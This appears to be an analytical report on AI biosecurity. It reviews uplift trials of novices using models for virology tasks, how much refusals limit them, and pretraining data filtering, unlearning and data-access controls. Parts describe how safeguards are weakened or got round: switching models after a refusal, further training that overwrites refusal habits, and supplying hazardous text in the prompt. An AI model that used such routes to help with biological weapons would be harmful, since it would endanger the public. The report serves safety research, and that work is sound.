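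Strong product safeguards can also hide weaknesses in safety training. In long conversations about biological weapons, again without the extra safeguards, Mythos 5.1 behaved worse than Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 later improved in such conversations but did worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic warns against comparing scores between subjects, because each has its own grading criteria. Still, Mythos 5.1 declined in a domain where Anthropic had added some of its strongest classifiers. The UK institute's 7-hour figure likewise reflects all of a product's layers of protection, not safety training alone.

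### What each explanation predicts for a small science

The table compares the two explanations in their simplest forms, in which only one cause matters.

| Field | If scarce pretraining text is the cause | If low developer effort is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Little text, but developers consider it a serious threat | Weak protection | Strong protection |
| Plenty of text, but developers give it little attention | Strong protection | Weak protection |
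| Little text and little attention | Weak protection | Weak protection |

Many small sciences probably belong in the last row, where a weak result would fit both explanations. The results on illegal drugs seem to belong in the second row and to favour developer effort as the explanation. A field in the first row would best test whether effort can make up for a shortage of text, but no published red-team result clearly covers one. The BioTIER theme that most models answered also fits both explanations.

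Scarce data and low developer effort can also be linked. Safety examples have to be written or generated, so a shortage of them often results from low effort. Scarce pretraining text can also reduce effort. If a model knows little about a field, it will do badly on tests of dangerous capability there, which gives the developer less reason to build safeguards for it. A later model may know much more about the field before anyone revisits that decision.

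According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), test results help the company decide which safeguards to release with a model and what the next round of safety training should focus on. A field with few or no tests can therefore be repeatedly overlooked in both decisions.

Red teams could help separate the explanations by comparing a well-documented field with a little-documented one that the developer considers equally dangerous and has worked equally hard to protect. The same experts would test the safeguards in both fields, first with the product's classifiers off and then with them on. If the safeguards failed sooner in the little-documented field with the classifiers off, scarce pretraining text would become a more likely cause. If they failed sooner there only with the classifiers on, the weakness would be in the classifiers.

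A government institute would be well placed to run such a test, but it would need the developer's cooperation. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so. For the next release, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two private organisations, Frontier Design and METR, among the outside evaluators. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed the lack of legal powers to access models among the gaps in British regulation. The UK institute said it aimed to publish regular editions of its report, but no newer comparison by domain appears to have followed. Its public figures therefore describe systems released no later than October 2025.

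## Do refusals limit what novices can achieve in specialised biology?

Nobody has measured well how much refusals limit novices, because the main published trials compare people with and without AI, rather than people using the same model with and without its safeguards. The trials do show how much help refusals could withhold. Novices using mid-2025 models did much better at written and computer-based biology, but a large trial in a real laboratory found no significant benefit. On that evidence, refusals mattered more for planning and analysis than for laboratory work. That may be changing, since newer models make fewer of the mistakes that held novices back in the laboratory.

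### How an uplift study works

An uplift study compares the performance of people who have access to AI with that of people who do the same task without it. The comparison group usually has the internet, because novices can already learn a lot from search engines and videos, and researchers want to know what AI adds. Assigning people to groups at random makes it unlikely that one group was more able from the start. Many studies recruit novices because the worry is that AI could replace training that an attacker lacks.

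Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless proxy tasks that need similar skills. A proxy can exaggerate the danger, because a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and equipment, or understate it, if the attacker would have more time or better tools than the volunteers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked proxy results to real danger only loosely, expecting a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial to go with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

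Refusals are especially hard to study with harmless proxy tasks, because a model has little reason to decline routine molecular biology. Volunteers might get full help with the proxy from a model that would refuse to help with the dangerous work the proxy represents.

Two of the main results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If a share $p$ of people succeed, their odds of success are $p/(1-p)$, and the odds ratio is

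$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_{\text{AI}}/(1-p_{\text{AI}})}{p_{\text{net}}/(1-p_{\text{net}})}$$

where $p_{\text{AI}}$ is the success rate with AI and $p_{\text{net}}$ is the rate with the internet alone. If 20% of the internet group succeed, their odds are 0.25. An odds ratio of 4 raises the odds to 1, which is a success rate of 50%, or two and a half times the original rate rather than four times.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

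*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many knew some biology. They attended four-hour sessions, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI.

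The participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model how a virologist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

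However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. That doubling would have meant about 12% of the AI group completing the core tasks. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with AI seriously hindering novices or more than doubling their success rate.

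The more detailed results suggest a modest benefit from AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. That comparison is weaker evidence, because it leaves out 25 people and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks.

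Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. The steps aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, but the results do suggest that AI helped people get started and get further. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The best guess is therefore a small gain. It's still possible that there was no gain, but an increase much above 2.6-fold is unlikely for these models, tasks and users.

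### Lack of skill or bad advice?

A common explanation for the laboratory result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing rather than reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that novices needed to see techniques as well as read about them.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) offered a second explanation, based on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The team, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, looked at the part of one task that people could do entirely on a computer, choosing the right materials and method. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who reached this point as having chosen the right materials. But many had requested both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt,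 only 29 had a plan that could have worked.

Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the manual stage could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) that the original count implied. The higher figure probably overstates the whole group's manual skill, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. But it shows that manual skill was not the only obstacle. The models often gave wrong advice, and novices weren't well placed to notice.

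Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. A repeat of the trial with current models could therefore show more uplift.

It is less clear whether novices would benefit from using AI more. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between heavier use and success in cell culture. Neither result is strong evidence about whether heavier use helps, because participants chose how much to use the models. People may use AI more because they are enthusiastic or because they are stuck.

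Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that laboratory inexperience is a poor safeguard, since the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. This is the judgement of experienced laboratory scientists, not a trial result. The laboratory trial partly supports their view. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory. Inexperience seems to be a weak barrier to single techniques and a stronger one to a long series of them.

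### Biology on a computer

Novices gained much more from AI on the computer-based tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, ran the study with SecureBio and two universities. One group of ten people, mostly from the arts and social sciences, answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using the internet alone. A second group of 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI. The longest task allowed 13 hours.

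Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. This is a large effect, an increase by a factor of between three and four. The odds ratio was 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which both the paper and a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), incorrectly describe as 4.16 times more accurate.

The AI users did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and the internet group scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.53). The researchers suspect that AI would have helped people search the literature, but that having the paper made this unnecessary. The evidence for this is weak, since only about 15 people did the task and the instructions for one part contained an error. If the explanation is right, AI could be particularly useful to novices in small sciences, where the few relevant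 papers are hard to find.

Four of the sets had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. On a virology test, the novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while the experts scored 22.2%. On molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with AI scored 25.3%. The comparison favours the novices because they had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. The extra time can't explain why novices scored higher with AI than without it, because both groups of novices had the same limit.

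The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the novices' score. Many participants evidently failed to get the best answers out of the models, or failed to recognise them.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar benefit when people without scientific training wrote protocols (step-by-step instructions) for a virology procedure. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol of those who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this ratio would mean that 54% of the AI group did.

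The institute scores AI-written protocols out of ten, and a score below five means that something essential is missing. It has confirmed in a laboratory that some of the higher-scoring protocols work, which makes its scores more credible than those from a purely written assessment. But a novice may still fail with a protocol that works for a trained scientist.

### Why the results differ

The age of the models doesn't explain why the laboratory trial and the Scale study disagree. Participants in both used models from the same few months, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

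The type of task explains more. In a written test, a novice can submit the model's answer, and about 80% of the AI users in the Scale study asked for direct answers at some point. In a laboratory, a novice has to carry out the advice, notice when it is wrong, and get a series of steps right. Scale AI kept its study digital partly because people would still have to turn any knowledge they gained into action.

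The studies also measured success differently. The Scale study scored each question separately, while the main measure in the laboratory study required a person to complete three difficult tasks. A modest improvement on each task could be useful and still leave nearly everyone unable to complete all three.

The models also gave poor advice on the computer-based part of the laboratory trial, so the divide isn't simply between written and manual work. That part was more like real research than an exam is, because participants had to work out what to ask, supply the right context and judge the reply. The writer of a good exam question has already done much of this for the model. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test built from raw experimental data for a similar reason. OpenAI notes that tests based on published charts may miss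 the ambiguous images and conflicting observations found in everyday laboratory work.

Model age matters more when applying these results to current systems. Developers released four new leading models while the laboratory trial was running, according to a commentary by one of the trial's authors, published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR recommends running such trials about twice a year to check the results of quicker tests.

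Newer results mostly concern trained scientists and written plans. In a 2026 trial of its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to plan for a catastrophic scenario. Those with the model averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, although the company's assessors did not consider any plan fully viable. Experts can benefit more than novices because they know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so the result is weak evidence of what a novice could do in a laboratory with the same model.

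### What participants said about refusals

The most quoted evidence about refusals comes from the Scale study. According to its summary, 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The study concludes that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations.

The figure can't support that conclusion by itself. It comes from general notes that participants wrote after each task and a language model then labelled, not from a survey question about refusals. The 89.6% are people whose notes gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. Some may have met refusals and not thought them worth mentioning, since the suggested topics included unhelpful answers but not safeguards.

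The labels also look unreliable. A separate label for refusals by AI appeared at least once for 24.7% of the people using AI and 22.1% of those in the comparison condition, who had no AI.

The participants were new to biology, but they may have been better than typical novices at getting answers out of a model. Some had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, and the researchers describe some as expert red-teamers.

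Elsewhere in the study, the researchers gave the longest virology task directly to four models, and two refused most or all of the requests. Participants could switch to another developer's model after a refusal, so strict refusals by one developer's models may have had little effect on what participants achieved.

### What the trials can show about refusals

A trial that measured the effect of safeguards would need at least three groups. One would have only the internet, one would have AI with its safeguards on, and one would have the same AI with them off. If the success rates are $p_{\text{net}}$, $p_{\text{on}}$ and $p_{\text{off}}$, then

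$$p_{\text{off}} - p_{\text{net}} = (p_{\text{off}} - p_{\text{on}}) + (p_{\text{on}} - p_{\text{net}})$$

The left side is all the uplift the model could provide. The first bracket on the right is the part that safeguards prevent, and the second is the part that gets through.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues comes close to measuring how much uplift novices get from models without safeguards. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so classifiers can't explain the lack of a significant benefit, though the models could still refuse on their own. If the available uplift was small, safeguards had little to prevent, at least for those tasks and users.

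Participants in the Scale study worked with safeguards in place and still gained a good deal of uplift. The study had no comparison group using the same models without safeguards, so we can't tell whether refusals prevented a lot more uplift or almost none.

Two earlier trials of attack planning, both from 2024, differed in their safeguards, and neither found a significant benefit from AI. In RAND's trial, participants used public versions of two models and found refusals an obstacle. OpenAI's trial gave its expert participants a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. Comparing the two doesn't settle whether refusals limit novices, because the trials used different models, people and tasks. The models were also much weaker than current ones, so they may have offered little help for refusals to prevent.

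Zhang, Knight and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. The reanalysis of the laboratory trial makes this believable, since the models' accidental errors misled novices. Deliberately giving wrong answers would be hard to defend as a policy, because it would also mislead honest researchers, who could waste months or get hurt. After a refusal, they can at least look for help elsewhere.

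All these trials used virology and molecular biology, which are heavily documented, and none compared a large field with a small one. In a small field, the internet group would find fewer guides and probably no instructional videos, which novices in the laboratory valued most. A model that could answer questions about the field accurately might then help more than models did in these trials, and its refusals would matter more. If the model's answers were poor, refusals would withhold little useful help.

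## What happens when developers remove hazardous science from the training data?

Models trained without hazardous text know much less about the hazardous subject, and published tests have found little loss of general knowledge. Developers use data filtering to remove selected text or biological sequences before they train a model. They deliberately make data on the subject scarce because safety depends less on refusals if the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

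Developers filter training data to lower $k$, the chance that a model knows enough to help. Filtering could also raise $m$, the chance that a model with enough knowledge misses the hazard, because documents about a dangerous subject often contain warnings about it. None of the filtering studies described here measured this effect.

### Filtering a language model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Their filter had two stages. First, software searched every document for terms that a language model had picked out of 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it judged hazardous. Its training examples included ordinary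 biology, so it could keep a harmless paper that mentioned pathogens. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

For most of the training text, the researchers used only the word search and removed everything it flagged, 8.4% of the documents, because they preferred removing too much to missing something. In one version, they added the classifier for a shorter final stage of training, which cut the share removed there from 9.4% to 5.0%. They replaced the removed documents with ones that the word search had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the model still trained on about as much science.

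The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that are harmless but cover related knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, close to the 50% that the researchers trained their unfiltered model to reach. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

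The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge. The researchers also tested school and college biology, but they left virology and medical genomics out of their measures of harmless knowledge because those subjects overlap with the hazardous questions. Leaving them out is reasonable when checking for accidental damage, but it means the results can't show how much a virologist would lose by using a filtered model.

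The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of additional training on text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. This resistance isn't absolute, though, and the researchers didn't test longer training. Additional training on unrelated text restored none of the hazardous knowledge, since it can't supply facts that a model never learned. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues found that unrelated training can, however, overwrite a habit of refusing.

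### Information supplied in the request

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

Circuit breaking, a later training step that disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, was better than filtering at preventing models from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. Models trained this way answered questions poorly even when the abstract they were given contained the answer. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave broader protection than either alone, although no combination worked in every test.

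The researchers doubt that a search tool would make a filtered model much more dangerous, because anyone who can give the model a search tool could also search without the model. I find this less convincing for a small science. A novice may not know which papers to look for or how to read them, but current research agents can find the papers and interpret them. In *SciHazard*, one agent's answers were more harmful than those of the model alone, which suggests that search can supply information a model lacks.

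The same weakness can be useful in a product that the developer hosts. The developer could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive research only when vetted scientists use it. This would be another form of verified access.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false statements about hazardous biology, hoping to do more than keep them ignorant of the subject. This did no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess well.

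### Does a filtered model refuse less?

A filtered model can still use information supplied to it, so its refusals still matter. O'Brien and colleagues did not test refusals because their models had no chatbot training, and so no safety training of the usual kind. If models learn to recognise harm from pretraining text, as *AlphaAlign* claims, a filtered model could be worse at noticing that a supplied document is dangerous. But it might also do well, since the remaining text contains a great deal about harm in general.

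Because the filtered and unfiltered models are public, researchers could fairly easily test whether scarce pretraining text weakens refusal. They could give both models the same safety training, with no examples from hazardous biology, and then ask both for help with documents on that subject. The models would differ very little except in how much relevant text they had been trained on, so if the filtered model refused less often, that would be direct evidence of the effect. However, the models are small and dated, so a null result would be weak evidence about current ones.

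### Filters can miss hazards too

Anthropic's experiment had a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to score how harmful each document was, removed those above a threshold and replaced them with other text. They targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the share of the model's advantage over chance that survived was

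$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.67$$

This is the basis for the headline figure of a 33% reduction. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine percentage points above chance on hazardous science, so the experiment is weak evidence of what filtering would do to a model that knows the subject well.

Stricter thresholds mainly made the model worse at harmless chemistry and biology. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents unexpectedly failed when the researchers added it as a second check on real training text, and the model's score on hazardous science rose slightly. They suggest this happened because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

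Filters are likely to make more mistakes in small sciences. A word list drawn from known hazardous papers will miss a danger that those papers don't discuss, and a classifier may misclassify writing unlike the examples it was trained on. A few missed papers would not have mattered much for the models of 2022, which seldom learned facts from so little text. Larger models store many more rare facts, so a filter has to be more thorough to have the same effect on them.

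Filtering also leaves the model's general skills intact. Hazardous work in a small branch of biology probably relies heavily on standard methods that no developer would want to remove.

### Unlearning after training

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so some researchers try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which they call unlearning. Jiang and colleagues tested one unlearning method on two older open-weight models, Mixtral and Zephyr. The method targeted hazardous material in biology, chemistry and computing. The table shows each model's policy violation rates on SOSBench and its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

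| | Mixtral before | Mixtral after | Zephyr before | Zephyr after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.792 | 0.572 | 0.930 | 0.870 |
| Chemistry | 0.670 | 0.658 | 0.750 | 0.778 |
| Other four sciences, average | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| MMLU score | 68.2% | 67.1% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

Mixtral gave 110 fewer violating answers to the 500 biology requests, but it still gave 286. Zephyr improved much less. Neither model changed much in the sciences the method did not target, so removing knowledge of one science evidently doesn't make a model more careful in others. Safety training, by contrast, can make a model more cautious about everything.

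The chemistry result is unexpected because the method targeted chemistry, yet violation rates hardly changed. SOSBench takes its chemistry hazards from a fire-safety standard, and the unlearning may not have covered them. If so, the result illustrates how narrow unlearning can be, because hazards that nobody selects for removal stay in the model.

The altered Mixtral may have refused more biology requests or given useless answers. If the grader counted some wrong answers as violations, the method removed more usable knowledge than the table suggests.

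### Models trained on proteins and genomes

Some biological models are trained on sequences instead of text. A protein model, for example, learns to fill in hidden amino acids in a chain. Biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Because users enter sequences rather than written requests, the models have no stated purpose to judge, and refusal in the usual sense hardly applies.

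Developers also tend to release these models openly, and anyone who runs a copy can remove a classifier attached to it. Filtering the training data has therefore become the usual safeguard. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins.

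Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested how well removing hazardous data works. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Of the filters they tested, the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect people.

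The next table shows how much better the models became at predicting the effects of mutations, from the smallest model to the largest. Predictions are scored by their rank correlation with laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The filtered models' training data contained no proteins labelled as viral.

| | Unfiltered models | Filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | +0.196 | +0.071 |
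| Other proteins | +0.232 | +0.231 |

As model size increased, the filtered models improved about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins (95% interval 13% to 60%) and virtually as much on other proteins. The effect of filtering therefore grew with size, and it made no significant difference to this task in the smaller models. Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies that found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. These results give some reassurance that larger models won't simply work out what the filter removed, although leading models have many more parameters and can also reason and search.

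Most of the average loss on viral proteins came from a single family of viruses. On mutations, this was the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss in the largest model. The loss also tended to be greater for families on which the unfiltered model did better. Kandpal and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they deleted documents about trivia.

AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes the filtering as effective and selective, but the paper calls it "moderately effective", which fits the uneven results better. The protection did not necessarily last once other people could modify the model.

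### The cost to legitimate science

Filtering hazardous science out of the training data removes that knowledge for every user, whatever their credentials. Virologists and vaccine designers want accurate predictions about viral proteins, and a filtered model gives them worse ones. They may not realise that anything is missing, because the model can give a poor answer instead of refusing.

Removing hazardous science is easier to justify for open-weight models, where the developer can't check users or watch for misuse. A company that hosts its own model can use classifiers and verified access and relax them if they prove too strict, whereas restoring filtered knowledge requires further training. Maiwald and colleagues mention a possible compromise in which training confines the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model. The developer could then delete that part from the public version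 and keep it in a version for trusted users.

Losing 8% of all documents is tolerable if the losses are spread across many fields, but a small field whose ordinary vocabulary overlaps with the word list might lose most of its papers. Even then, an average score for biology would barely drop. O'Brien and colleagues' second stage reduces this risk if its classifier can judge that field's papers accurately.

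### Controlling access to new biological data

When one developer filters out hazardous data, others can still train on it if it is freely available. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose restricting access to a small part of the data itself. They sort biological data into five levels by how much it might contribute to dangerous abilities in an AI model. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. At higher levels, controls tighten from managed access, through identity checks and approval of each use, to secure computing environments where scientists can analyse data but not take copies away.

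An independent board would write the rules, which would cover only newly created data and apply to companies as well as to scientists with government grants. Existing committees for sensitive data are often slow and hard to challenge, according to the proposal, so researchers would get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body.

There are good practical reasons to control hazardous data before it is published. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that data can't be recalled once it is on the open web. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological AI tools will keep needing large datasets, and such data takes money and expertise to produce. Controls could also let developers release filtered models openly with less worry, because the missing data would be hard to get.

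Data controls in general have broader support than this scheme. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a framework for governing such data, but according to Bloomfield and colleagues the group endorsed data controls in general. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also treats the governance of biological data as one of four areas of prevention, alongside general-purpose AI, biological AI tools, and the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

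Bloomfield and colleagues reserve their strictest level of control for data that links changes in a virus to changes in how it behaves, because they assume models can't easily infer these links from sequences alone. They accept that this assumption needs testing. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences without such data. If that becomes common, the restrictions would burden scientists and withhold little from AI developers. Other countries would also need to adopt similar rules, or the same data could appear elsewhere.

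Outbreaks are a harder problem. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a significant outbreak, and a related policy paper in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), gives expert panels a role in granting such exceptions. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an otherwise sympathetic blog post, points out how early those panels would have had to act. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and companies were using related data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. An exception that takes effect automatically when a health agency reports a new disease would avoid the wait for a panel's decision, but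 it would also release some data about outbreaks that turn out to be minor.

Even a well-run scheme would mostly affect specialised biological models, because it covers new data about viruses. Language models learn from decades of published papers across every science, and those papers would stay public. Developers of language models would still have to decide for each field whether to filter the papers or rely on refusals.
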